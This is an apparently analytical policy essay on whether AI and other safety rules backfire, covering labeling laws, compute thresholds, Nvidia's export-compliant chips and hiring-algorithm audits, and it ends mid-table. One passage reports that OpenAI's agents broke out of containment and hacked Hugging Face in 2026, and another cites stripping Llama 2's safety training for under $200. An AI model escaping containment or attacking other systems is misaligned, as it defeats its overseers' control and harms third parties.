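Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that machines can detect it. Organizations that use such systems to make deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial. A missing label can bring a fine, but the article has no penalty for labeling a genuine photograph. The article exempts tools that only assist with standard editing, which should keep the label off many lightly retouched pictures.

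China's labeling measures, in force since September 2025, put more pressure on platforms to label posts. A platform that detects signs of AI generation in a post must label it as suspected AI content, even if the file has no hidden mark and the user has declared nothing. The measures forbid malicious forgery of labels, but that ban does not cover a platform that labels too much out of caution. California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, relies more on hidden marks, which can spread to harmless content without taking up readers' attention. Large providers must embed these marks in images, video and audio, and must give users the option of adding a visible label.

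AI labels are also riskier than food labels. A baker usually has no wish to hide an allergen, but a fraudster wants a fake video to pass as real and will remove the label or use a tool that never adds one. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 videos are AI-generated, and that 90 of those are harmless and labeled while the other 10 are unlabeled frauds. The chance that an unlabeled video is fraudulent is then 1.1 percent, slightly higher than the 1 percent for all videos.

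If viewers know this, the labels do little damage. But if they come to trust unlabeled videos more than they did before the rule, the frauds will fool more people, and the rule will increase the harm it was meant to reduce. Misinformation researchers call this added trust in unlabeled content the implied truth effect. More labels on harmless content could strengthen it, because viewers would come to expect a label on anything artificial. For the AI labeling laws, this is still an argument from incentives.

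### Risk disclosures and incident reports

The state laws on frontier models invite a different kind of over-labeling because they require developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments. A developer's lawyers may prefer to repeat the same paragraph for every release, saying that any model could assist a cyberattack or evade human control. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a claim that something "could" happen is hard to prove false. If every model comes with the same paragraph, readers cannot tell which one worried its developer. Along the lines of OEHHA's remedy, developers could partly address this by naming the particular capability they tested and the result.

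Incident reports have the same asymmetry. A developer can be fined for failing to report, while a needless report takes some staff time and perhaps causes embarrassment. Suppose a state office can investigate 50 reports a year, and 10 of the reports it receives concern serious incidents. If it receives 50 reports, it can investigate them all, including the 10 serious ones. If cautious developers send 500 and the office cannot tell which are serious, it will investigate only one of those 10 on average.

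Such a flood of reports is less likely in California, where most reportable incidents involve actual harm, than in New York and Illinois, where the reporting deadline starts to run once a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred. That gives developers in those two states reason to report before they are sure. Even an overwhelmed office would probably learn more than one that received no reports, unless officials or the public took its silence about an incident to mean that nothing serious had happened.

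## How often do rules make the harm they target worse?

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often rules backfire. The most famous example probably never happened. In better-documented cases, people did respond perversely to a rule or a payment, but it is often unclear whether total harm rose.

### Cobras in India and rats in Hanoi

Economists sometimes call a policy that backfires a "cobra effect", after a story that has little historical evidence behind it, according to The Week's *Cobra skin and rat tails* (2019). In the story, British officials in colonial Delhi paid a bounty for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect it. When the officials found out and stopped paying, the breeders released their snakes, and Delhi had more cobras than before.

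The Friends of Snakes Society, an Indian conservation group, traced the story of people breeding cobras for bounties through newspapers and government archives in *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*. It found plenty of snake bounties but no record of a breeding operation or a prosecution. The Madras Presidency, in southern India, began paying two annas for each venomous snake in 1872. People brought in 74 snakes in March 1872 and 425,057 in March 1873. In May 1873, after paying out £15,728 in a year, the government halved the reward and limited it to cobras. A newspaper then reported that "it was alleged" that some people bred cobras, but added that the surrounding wild land held more snakes than anyone could catch.

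The jump in claims doesn't settle the question, because an effective bounty and a corrupt one would both bring in more dead snakes. But cobras would have been hard to farm. In 1887 the Bombay Natural History Society told the government that cobras had never been known to breed in confinement. It thought the rumor came from people who gathered wild eggs and hatched them, which would not have added any snakes. The conservation group has a stake in the answer, since it wants people to stop using the term "cobra effect", and missing records cannot prove that nobody bred a cobra, but the evidence for breeding is still only a rumor.

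The rat bounty in Hanoi is better recorded. In 1902 French officials feared that rats would bring plague from China, so they paid residents to kill them. The historian Michael G. Vann found the daily kill totals in a colonial archive (Gilbert 2018, *Interview with Michael G. Vann*). The totals rose from 500 on the first day to 20,112 on June 21, according to Saigoneer's *The Great Hanoi Rat Massacre*. City hall didn't want thousands of carcasses, so it paid about a cent for each tail. After about three months, officials noticed live rats without tails outside the city. Investigators then discovered villagers farming rats, and later a black market that brought tails to Hanoi from across northern Vietnam.

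Officials in Hanoi saw that people were breeding rats for the bounty, but nobody counted the living rats, so the records do not show whether the bounty left the city with more rats than it would otherwise have had. Rats bred in villages may not have added to the risk of plague in the city, and a tail brought in from elsewhere could mean one fewer rat where it came from.

### Credits for destroying a waste gas

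Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce HFC-23, a waste gas that warms the climate thousands of times as strongly as carbon dioxide. Under the United Nations' Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), a factory in a developing country earned 11,700 credits for each ton of HFC-23 it burned. Each credit let a buyer in a richer country emit one more ton of carbon dioxide.

A factory could therefore earn more by making more waste. The UN panel that reviewed the crediting methods had discussed this danger in the scheme's early stages, according to CDM Meth Panel's *Note on AM0001 “Incineration of HFC 23 Waste Streams”*. The rules limited both the refrigerant output and the waste ratio (tons of HFC-23 per ton of HCFC-22) that could earn credits. In simplified form:

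**yearly credits = 11,700 × output, up to its limit × waste ratio, up to its limit**

The output limit was the factory's highest yearly output between 2000 and 2004. The ratio limit was the factory's lowest yearly ratio in the same period or 3 percent, whichever was lower.

Suppose a factory can earn credits on at most 10,000 tons of output and a waste ratio of 3 percent. Running at both limits, it burns 300 tons of HFC-23 and earns 3.51 million credits. If it halves its waste ratio, it loses half of those credits, worth $17.55 million at a hypothetical price of $10 each. The factory gains nothing by exceeding the limits, but it still has a strong reason not to fall below them.

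Carbon Market Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010) examined 19 projects and 163 monitoring reports. Before the scheme, factories' ratios of waste to refrigerant varied from 1.64 to 5.44 percent. Once factories could earn credits, most kept their ratio at or just above their own limit. Two factories reached their output limit early and made less waste per ton of refrigerant while they kept running without credits. According to the CDM Meth Panel, one of them, in Changshu, China, averaged 1.1 percent for five months at normal output, below its lowest yearly ratio of 1.64 percent before the scheme.

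Comparing a factory with itself rules out many other explanations, but two factories are a small sample, and the waste ratio also depends on things like the age of the catalyst. The output figures cover more factories, and the CDM Meth Panel found that twelve stopped making HCFC-22 when they reached their limit. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, concluded that the scheme's rules appeared to determine how much refrigerant the factories made more than anything else did.

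The harm came from the credits, which let buyers emit more without a matching cut elsewhere. The extra waste gas did not itself warm the climate, because the factories burned it. But the limits stayed fixed while demand for refrigerant grew, so a factory might also destroy gas it would otherwise have released and earn nothing for it.

In *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (2016), Munnings, Leard and Bento compared the two effects for 12 factories in China and Mexico from 2006 to 2013. The table gives their results for the way they think the scheme most likely operated, under three projections of what the factories would have done without it.

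| Without the scheme | Credited cuts that did not happen (tons of HFC-23) | Real cuts that earned no credits (tons of HFC-23) | Net change in emissions (million tons of CO₂ equivalent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories gradually install incinerators anyway | 11,484 | 3,507 | +118 |
| Modest growth in HFC-23 until 2008, then none | 5,926 | 5,941 | about 0 |
| Continued growth, no incinerators | 187 | 34,187 | −503 |

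The researchers think a net effect near zero is likely. They knew of no factory in a developing country that had installed an incinerator outside the scheme, which makes the first row hard to believe. The factories' response was observed, but whether it outweighed the scheme's benefits has only been modeled, and the answer depends on which projection is used.

*Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Calel, 2011) uses a simple game to explain why officials might grant credits to a project they know to be harmful. Suppose a new factory would emit 100 tons without an incinerator and 10 with one, while the developer's next-best project would emit 5. Without credits, the developer would choose the next-best project. Once the factory exists, however, it will emit 100 tons if officials refuse credits and 10 if they grant them, so they grant them. The developer expects this and builds the factory, so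 emissions are 10 tons instead of 5. The model only partly fits the HFC-23 case, because the CDM excluded new HCFC-22 factories.

The officials were also tougher than the model predicts. The CDM's board suspended the HFC-23 method in 2010 (Carbon Market Watch, 2011), and a later version used a default waste ratio of 1 percent. The EU's carbon market stopped accepting the credits after April 2013. But ending the payments was also risky. Munnings and colleagues cite an estimate that the factories could release the equivalent of 112 million tons of carbon dioxide a year if they left the scheme.

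Russian factories reacted more strongly under a sister scheme for industrialized countries, which left most oversight to the governments hosting the projects. Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss published a study of four Russian plants in 2015. At one plant, the waste ratio for another potent gas, sulfur hexafluoride, rose from 2 percent to 16.9 percent after crediting began, according to *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* (Yeo, 2015). SEI's *Joint Implementation undermined global climate ambition, study finds* explains that the operators of three plants removed the safeguards in 2011 and then increased production of the gases to unprecedented levels. The contrast suggests that the CDM's limits prevented much of the gaming, but not all of it.

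Yeo also reports an estimate that the sister scheme raised global emissions by about 600 million tons. That figure covers all the scheme's poor-quality credits, including those for projects that companies would have carried out anyway, so it does not measure the perverse response.

### California's thicker plastic bags

The bounties and the credits paid people, while most safety rules restrict them, so California's plastic bag law is a closer parallel. It barred grocery stores and some other shops from handing out thin single-use plastic bags, but let them sell thicker ones, which it classed as reusable, for at least 10 cents. Mark Murray, the director of Californians Against Waste, told the Los Angeles Times that such bags "barely existed" before the law (*California's war on plastic bag use seems to have backfired*, 2024). Customers rarely used the thick bags more than once, according to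 the City of Hayward.

Californians threw away 157,385 tons of plastic bags in 2014, the year the state's plastic bag ban passed, and 231,072 tons in 2022, a rise of 47 percent. The amount per thousand people rose from 4.08 tons to 5.89. OPB's *California's first plastic bag ban made things worse. Now it's trying again* (2024) dates the higher figure to 2021.

These figures compare two years in one state, with no similar state as a control. The 2014 figure comes from two years before the law took effect, because a referendum suspended the law until voters approved it in November 2016, according to CalRecycle's *SB 270 Report to the Legislature*. The later figure dates from the pandemic, which changed how people shopped. A long-running upward trend is a less likely explanation, because the City of Hayward puts bag waste in 2004 at roughly 8 pounds per person, about the same as in 2014.

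Whether the law backfired also depends on which harm it was meant to reduce. Suppose a thick bag weighs five times as much as a thin one. If every bag in the later year was thick, a 47 percent rise in weight would mean about 70 percent fewer bags. Waste would have gone up by weight even though far fewer bags could blow into rivers. So the tonnage supports the claim that the law increased plastic waste, but it is weak evidence about litter.

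The legislature closed the gap with SB 1053, which took effect on January 1, 2026, more than nine years after the original law did. Covered stores may now provide only recycled paper bags at checkout, for at least 10 cents each, according to CalRecycle. In the cost formula, the state removed the thick bag from the lawful actions instead of raising its price.

### Partial offset and reversal

People often react to a safety measure in a way that cancels some of its benefit. Suppose a device would prevent 100 deaths a year if drivers behaved as before, but drivers feel safer and take more risks. If the extra risk causes 30 deaths, the offset is partial and the device still saves 70 lives. If it causes 100, the offset is full and the device saves no lives on net. The response is perverse only if it causes more than 100 deaths, because total deaths are then higher than they were without the device.

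The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known claim of a full offset in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). From the late 1960s, federal standards required American carmakers to fit seat belts, padded dashboards and other protective equipment. Engineering studies implied that yearly road deaths would have been 20 percent higher without this equipment. Peltzman projected deaths after the standards from how deaths had varied with income, speed, alcohol and other factors before them. Actual deaths were close to the projection, as if the standards had not reduced deaths at all. His figures over time suggested that fewer car occupants died but more pedestrians did, as one would expect if drivers had become less careful.

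Even if Peltzman was right, the standards did not raise total deaths. They could still have made things worse for pedestrians, who faced the extra risk without getting the protection, so whether a rule increases harm can depend on whose harm one counts.

Later studies found that drivers offset much less of the safety gain. Robert Crandall and John Graham concluded in 1984 that drivers probably reacted to the standards, but that the equipment saved far more lives than were lost to that reaction. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) studied laws that made drivers wear seat belts, using differences in belt use across American states over time. They found that greater belt use reduced total traffic deaths, though by less than the government had estimated, and found no significant evidence that it made driving more careless. This counts against the general idea that drivers cancel out any safety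 gain by taking more risks, though it does not directly refute Peltzman's result, which concerned equipment standards rather than belt laws.

### Predictions of backfire

In *Paradoxes of the Regulatory State* (1990), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described several ways regulation can defeat its own purpose. Strict standards for new cars can raise their price and keep older, dirtier or more dangerous cars on the road. Very strict rules on toxic substances can make officials so reluctant to act that they leave many substances unregulated. Disclosure requirements can leave people less informed when products carry too many labels. Sunstein still thought many rules had worked well, and he wanted legislators to anticipate these reactions. His list is useful for checking a new rule, but it doesn't show how often these effects outweigh a rule's benefits.

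In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman explained why claims of backfire need particular care. He traced three arguments that opponents had used against reforms since the French Revolution: that a reform will worsen the problem it addresses (perversity), change nothing (futility), or endanger an earlier achievement (jeopardy). Critics of poor relief, for instance, made the perversity argument when they said that it created poverty. Peltzman's finding of a full offset is closer to futility than to perversity, and the two cannot both be true of the same outcome.

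Hirschman accepted that perverse effects do occur, but he complained that opponents habitually predicted them, whatever the reform. Such predictions carry little information. Suppose 5 percent of rules backfire, and critics predict backfire for 90 percent of the rules that do and 80 percent of those that don't. Hearing the prediction should then raise our estimate of the chance that a rule will backfire only from 5 percent to 5.6 percent. A critic who names a cheaper harmful action and shows that firms could lawfully take it offers much better evidence.

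In 1877 the Bombay government in colonial India opposed higher rewards for killing snakes, based on an untested prediction that they would "put a premium on breeding" snakes. According to the Friends of Snakes Society, the government cited no case of breeding, and officials did not ask naturalists about this until ten years later.

### Why famous failures cannot supply a rate

Lists of policy failures tend to include the cobra bounty, sesame added to bread, and landowners who destroyed habitat before the law could protect it. Such lists are a biased sample, because a rule that backfires makes a better story than one that works slightly less well than intended. Suppose 20 of 1,000 rules backfire, and 10 of those become famous, along with 5 of the other 980. Two-thirds of the famous rules would then have backfired, compared with 2 percent of all rules.

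Counts of perverse responses can also be too low. A perverse response may go unnoticed if nobody measures the right thing, and agencies have little reason to publicize their own failures. Even well-known cases, such as the added sesame and the Hanoi rats, often lack a measure of total harm.

No systematic review appears to have measured how often safety regulation in general makes the harm it targets worse, so the rate is unknown. To estimate it, researchers would have to choose a set of rules before knowing how they turned out, then compare the harm under each rule with a credible estimate of the harm without it.

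The cases also differ too much from frontier AI laws to serve as a proxy for them. Income from credits for HFC-23, a waste gas, could exceed the value of the refrigerant a factory produced, according to the CDM Meth Panel. The frontier AI laws offer developers no comparable payment. Whether they invite perverse responses depends on which actions they make cheaper or more expensive.

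## Do thresholds and definitions lead firms to stay just outside an AI rule?

Firms stay just outside a rule when crossing a threshold brings a costly duty all at once. The clearest AI case is Nvidia, which redesigned its chips to fall below American export limits. Nobody has shown that a developer kept a frontier model small to escape a safety law. Some of the most capable models may fall outside the American state laws anyway, because developers now need less computation to train them.

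### Why firms cluster below a line

In this hypothetical example, a law imposes duties that cost $5 million per model and apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Without the law, four developers would each choose a model somewhat above that threshold. The table shows what each would lose by shrinking its model to the threshold. All the figures are invented.

| Preferred size (operations) | Profit lost by shrinking to 10²⁶ | Cost of the duties | Cheaper choice |
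|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 × 10²⁶ | $0.5 million | $5 million | Shrink |
| 1.1 × 10²⁶ | $2 million | $5 million | Shrink |
| 1.2 × 10²⁶ | $8 million | $5 million | Accept the duties |
| 1.5 × 10²⁶ | $50 million | $5 million | Accept the duties |

A developer slightly above the threshold loses little by using less compute, because the last few operations were worth barely more than they cost. In this example, the loss grows with the square of the cut, so every developer that would have chosen between 1 × 10²⁶ and 1.16 × 10²⁶ operations stops at the threshold. Models would cluster there, leaving a gap just above it. If the duties cost $20 million, the gap would extend to 1.32 × 10²⁶ operations.

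Clustering weakens a rule, but it does not by itself increase harm. Suppose the second developer's model would pose 10 units of risk with no law, and the duties would cut that to 8. If the developer shrinks the model to avoid the duties, the risk might be 9.5, because a smaller model is slightly less capable. The law then achieves a quarter of the possible reduction in risk, and the public is still slightly safer than without it. The response is perverse only if the method of staying below the threshold is itself more dangerous.

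*The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (2018), by Koichiro Ito and James Sallee, examines how carmakers responded to Japan's fuel-economy standard, which set laxer targets for heavier cars. The target fell in steps as weight rose. Cars clustered at the weights where the target dropped, and when the government moved the steps, the clusters moved too. Ito and Sallee estimated that carmakers had made about 10 percent of vehicles heavier, by 110 kilograms on average. Extra weight makes a car burn more fuel, which the standard was meant to reduce. But the heavier cars still had to meet a target, so the clustering doesn't show that they burned more fuel than they would have with no standard.

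Many French labor laws begin to apply at 50 employees, and Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen (2016) found a sharp drop in the number of firms at that size. In the years they studied, one of the duties that began at 50 was to set up a health and safety committee. This is a milder case because a firm that stopped at 49 employees would have had no committee without the law either.

### Where the AI laws draw their lines

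Lawmakers like compute thresholds partly because a developer can estimate how much compute it will use before training starts, while nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do until it exists. According to *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), specific rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested, called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary".

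The European and Californian lines differ in more than the number of operations.

| | EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Models below the line | Commission can still designate them | Not covered |
| Later training | Counts toward the total | Counts toward the total |
| Another company's changes to a model | Modifier becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the original compute | No separate test |
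| Company size | No revenue test | Main duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue |

The EU's compute threshold creates only a presumption. Providers above the threshold can contest the presumption, and the Commission can apply the rule to a model below the threshold if it judges the model equally capable. Staying just below the threshold, at 9 × 10²⁴ operations, therefore protects a provider less in the EU than staying at 9 × 10²⁵ does in California.

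The one-third test comes from guidelines the Commission published in 2025. If the original developer used 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model, another company can use up to 10²⁵ more to adapt it without becoming a provider. This spares thousands of small businesses that make minor changes. But the test measures how much computation a change takes, regardless of how dangerous the change is. In *BadLlama* (2023), Pranav Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200, a tiny fraction of what the original training cost.

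California counts later training toward its threshold, so a developer can't avoid the rule by splitting one large run into a small model and a long series of updates. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) also covers a developer from the start of training if it intends to cross the threshold. The text is less clear about a company that modifies someone else's model. The definition of a frontier model counts the original run, but the definition of a frontier developer depends on how much computing power the developer "has used, or intends to use". A company that added 10²⁴ operations to a model another firm had trained with 10²⁶ could argue that it had used only the 10²⁴.

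CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that American bills often pair a high compute threshold with a test of cost or revenue. The revenue test is meant to spare small companies, and firms are unlikely to cluster just below it. To get under the $500 million threshold in California's SB 53, a company with $510 million in revenue and a 20 percent profit margin would give up about $2 million a year in profit, and it would have to stop growing to stay there. Splitting the business in two wouldn't help, because SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliates.

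The revenue test can also miss companies that aren't trying to avoid it. It uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a company whose revenue jumped from $200 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 would escape the main duties until 2028. A laboratory funded by investors rather than sales could train the most capable model in the world and never reach $500 million in revenue.

The definition of an incident can also leave a gap. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the event did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Most incidents on the state's list require an injury or worse. Herbosch (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the same hack was reportable under the EU's law,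 but warns that future incidents may not be. The results differ because the two laws define an incident differently, and nothing suggests that OpenAI arranged its conduct to fit California's definition.

### How a capable model ends up below a compute line

A compute threshold works as long as training compute is a good guide to what a model can do. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* argues that it was a reasonable guide when the EU drafted its law. At that time, 90 to 99 percent of training compute went to pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Later stages now add much more of a model's ability, and developers can make models more capable in several ways that a measure of training compute partly or wholly misses.

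Distillation is one way to build a capable model below a compute threshold. A developer trains a large "teacher" model, then trains a smaller "student" on the teacher's answers. The student can come close to the teacher on many tasks because it learns from worked examples instead of raw text. If training the teacher took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and training the student took 2 × 10²⁵, the teacher is above the threshold in California's SB 53 and the student is well below it. The law does not mention the computation spent on a separate teacher. If one company trains both models, the teacher still makes it a frontier developer, but a company that distilled a rival's model might never train anything above the threshold.

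The EU's guidelines come closer to closing this gap, because they count the computation a developer uses to produce synthetic training data. But deciding what to include is hard. In its work on classifying compute, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre used AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, as a case study. AlphaGo Zero used far more computation to play the games than to learn from them, so a rule that counted only the learning would have missed most of the total.

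Developers can also spend more computation when people use the model, which leaves the training compute unchanged. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem on 20 percent of its attempts. If it makes ten independent attempts and a reliable checker picks out any correct one, the chance of success is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. This works best in areas such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Some dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a computer system, are also easy to check.

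Better algorithms have the broadest effect, because they reduce the computation needed for any given level of ability. If the requirement falls by a factor of *g* each year, a model that first took *C* operations drops below a threshold *T* after

**log(C / T) / log(g) years**

Let *g* be the factor by which the compute needed to match a given model falls each year. If *g* = 3, developers could match a model that first took 3 × 10²⁶ operations at California's threshold of 10²⁶ after one year, and at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ after 3.1 years. If *g* = 6, they could match it at the EU's threshold after 1.9 years.

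Meanwhile, the falling cost of computation is pushing other models over the same thresholds. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI similarly concluded from its own projections that regulators will have to either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time.

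The number of companies above a threshold also affects the politics. In October 2026 the investor David Sacks objected to a federal bill, which he said Anthropic had written, that would treat models above 10²⁵ operations as frontier models. He argued that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). His point partly fits the clustering example, because a fixed compliance cost matters more to a startup than to a giant, so a low threshold gives more firms a reason to trim a model to stay below it. But raising the threshold to spare startups would also exempt more of the efficient models.

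This is why *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute only as a first filter to pick out models for a closer look, and updating the threshold and combining it with other measures as the technology changes.

### The Claude models below 10²⁶ operations

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). He added that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to recent growth in capabilities, and that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. An Anthropic researcher clarified on Twitter that the 10²⁶ figure includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN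 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guessed that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded 10²⁶ operations, while several of the mid-sized Opus models did not. He also guessed that new training methods in 2026 had cut the operations needed by a factor of three. A model that once needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations would then need about 10²⁶, the threshold in SB 53.

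The exceptions matter because SB 53 covers companies that have trained a frontier model, but most of its duties apply only to particular models. If Nesov is right about Mythos and Fable, Anthropic is a large frontier developer and must publish and follow a safety framework, but only for its frontier models. It doesn't have to publish a transparency report when it releases a Claude model below the threshold. If that model causes a serious incident, the law encourages Anthropic to report it but doesn't require it to. None of these duties would bind Anthropic if no Claude model had crossed the threshold and the company had no training run under way that was meant to cross it.

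New York's law will have the same gap when it takes effect. In Europe, the systemic-risk duties cover a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is five times the threshold.

This doesn't show that Anthropic kept its models small to avoid the law, and several facts point the other way. Training with less computation saves money regardless of the law, and smaller models are cheaper to run for customers. SB 53's duties and fines are small by comparison. Deliberate avoidance would produce models bunched just below 10²⁶ operations, as French firms bunch at 49 employees, but Anthropic said that many of its models had used considerably less computation.

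A proper test of whether firms stay just below a compute threshold would need the training compute of many models from many developers, so that researchers could look for a cluster below the threshold and a gap above it. Those figures are not public. Outsiders had been overestimating Claude's compute until Anthropic corrected them, so neither they nor a regulator relying on public estimates could have told reliably which models the law covered.

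SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. It can only recommend changes. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust one of the definitions by regulation, but the legislature removed that power. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years.

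### Nvidia's chips for China

Nvidia's response to American export controls is the best observed case of an AI company designing a product to stay below a regulatory threshold. On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips that had both a processing score of at least 4,800 and a speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. The processing score is based on how many calculations a chip performs per second and how many bits long the numbers are. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI models, met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and a data exchange speed of exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

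About a month later Nvidia announced the A800 for the Chinese market. It calculated as fast as the A100, but Nvidia had cut the exchange speed to 400 gigabytes per second. The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so slowing one feature was enough to avoid it. Nvidia did the same with its newer H100 chip and sold the result as the H800.

The H800 was good enough to train a leading model. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 of these chips, and its engineers had arranged the work so that the chips exchanged less data. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute by multiplying six by the number of parameters active for each word fragment and by the number of fragments in the training data. For V3 that gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. This is below the EU's compute line, and V3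 was trained on chips below the export limit.

In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the limits' condition on exchange speed and added one on processing performance relative to chip area, so that companies could not get around the rule by selling many small, dense chips. Nvidia responded with the H20, whose processing score of 2,368 was just under the 2,400 threshold for chips of its density. The H20 calculated much more slowly than the H100 but could move data in and out of its memory faster, which helps when running a finished model. Like the old limits, the new ones left out a feature that mattered, in this case memory speed. The government required a license for the H20 in April 2025, then agreed that summer to grant licenses.

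The controls aimed to keep advanced computing power from China's military and its AI developers. Nvidia's redesign was observed avoidance that undid much of the rule's effect for a year. It was not a perverse response, because the A800 and H800 gave Chinese buyers nearly what they would have had without any rule, but not more. Critics argue that the controls pushed Chinese companies to use computation more efficiently and to develop their own chips, which could leave China stronger in the long run. That would be a perverse response, but it is unproven, because nobody knows how fast Chinese companies would have advanced with unlimited access to American chips.

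Chips are also easier than models to adjust to a threshold. Nvidia could change one specification and keep almost everything its customers wanted. A developer that scales back a training run loses some capability, unless it can recover that capability through distillation or by using more computation when the model runs.

### New York City's audits of hiring algorithms

An employer that decides for itself whether a rule applies can avoid the rule without changing its product. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires employers to obtain a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools and to post a summary online. This applies only when a tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment, which the city's regulations define as relying on the tool's score alone, giving it more weight than any other factor, or letting it overrule other conclusions.

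An employer that uses a score to rank 5,000 applicants can say that its recruiters give more weight to interviews. That may be true for the 50 people who reach an interview, but the score may have decided the outcome for the other 4,950.

In *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster, Briana Vecchione and colleagues (2024) reported that student investigators checked 391 employers and found that 18, fewer than 5 percent, had posted audits and 13 had posted the notices to applicants that the law also requires. The researchers could not tell how many of the rest were breaking the law, because an employer with no posted audit might not use such a tool, might have decided in good faith that the definition did not fit, or might have ignored the law.

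A later audit suggests that many employers had no right to stay silent. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city agency in charge had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while state auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. To the extent that those violations were real, the problem was weak enforcement, which changing the definition's scope would not have solved.

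Neither study measured discrimination. An employer that keeps using an unaudited tool exposes applicants to the same bias as before the law, so low compliance alone does not make them worse off, but they would be worse off if employers switched to a more biased way of hiring to stay outside the rule.

### Fryer's account of abandoned hiring algorithms

The Harvard economist Roland Fryer describes that kind of switch in *The Economics of Regulating AI*. He writes that he is working with companies that gave up hiring algorithms because of legal exposure, even though the algorithms had produced "more meritocratic outcomes than human judgment alone". He concludes that regulation meant to reduce discrimination is increasing it. He also criticizes an Illinois law on AI in hiring for defining AI so broadly that it may cover centuries-old statistical methods.

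Employers could plausibly drop hiring algorithms to reduce their legal risk, because an algorithm leaves records that a plaintiff can analyze, while a manager's private impressions are harder to examine. In an invented example, an employer's algorithm unfairly rejects 40 qualified applicants a year, and its managers would unfairly reject 60. Losing a lawsuit would cost $5 million, and the yearly chance of losing is 3 percent with the algorithm and 1 percent with the managers. Dropping the algorithm therefore saves $100,000 a year in expected legal losses. If the managers cost $50,000 a year more than the algorithm, the employer goes back to them, and 20 more people suffer discrimination each year.

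Fryer's statement is testimony and can't be used to measure the effect. He doesn't name the companies, give numbers, or say which law each company feared. He has seen the companies from the inside, so his account is better evidence than a guess based on incentives, but companies that seek an economist's help with hiring may not be typical. A company might also blame the law when it had other reasons for dropping a tool.

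An algorithm can also be more meritocratic without being less discriminatory, because it could choose more productive workers on average and still wrongly reject more qualified applicants from one group. To show that dropping the algorithm increased discrimination, researchers would need to compare how equally qualified applicants fared before and after the change, and to compare those employers with similar ones not affected by such a law. If Fryer's companies opened their hiring records, researchers could make at least the first comparison.

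## Can a duty to report hazards discourage firms from looking for them?

A reporting duty can discourage testing if a bad result would hurt a company more than learning about the problem would help it. Lawyers who handle data breaches already limit what investigators write down, for a similar reason. Nobody has shown that a reporting law has led an AI developer to test less, and the incident-reporting rules in the American state laws require so few reports that they give developers little reason to test less.

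### When ignorance is cheaper

A bad test result may oblige a company to notify a regulator or delay a release. The press may report it, and anyone who later sues may use it as evidence that the company knew about the danger. A company that never runs the test avoids these consequences, at least until someone gets hurt.

Suppose a test costs *T* and has a probability *q* of finding a hazard. A finding saves the company *F*, because it can fix the hazard before it loses customers or lawsuits. But the finding also costs *K* in paperwork, legal exposure and publicity. A company that cares only about money runs the test if

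**q × (F − K) > T**

In an invented example, a test costs $200,000, has a 10 percent chance of finding a hazard, and saves the company $5 million if it finds one.

| Law | Cost of a finding | Value of testing to the company | Expected cost of skipping the test | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reporting duty | $1 million | 10% × $4 million − $200,000 = $200,000 | $0 | Test |
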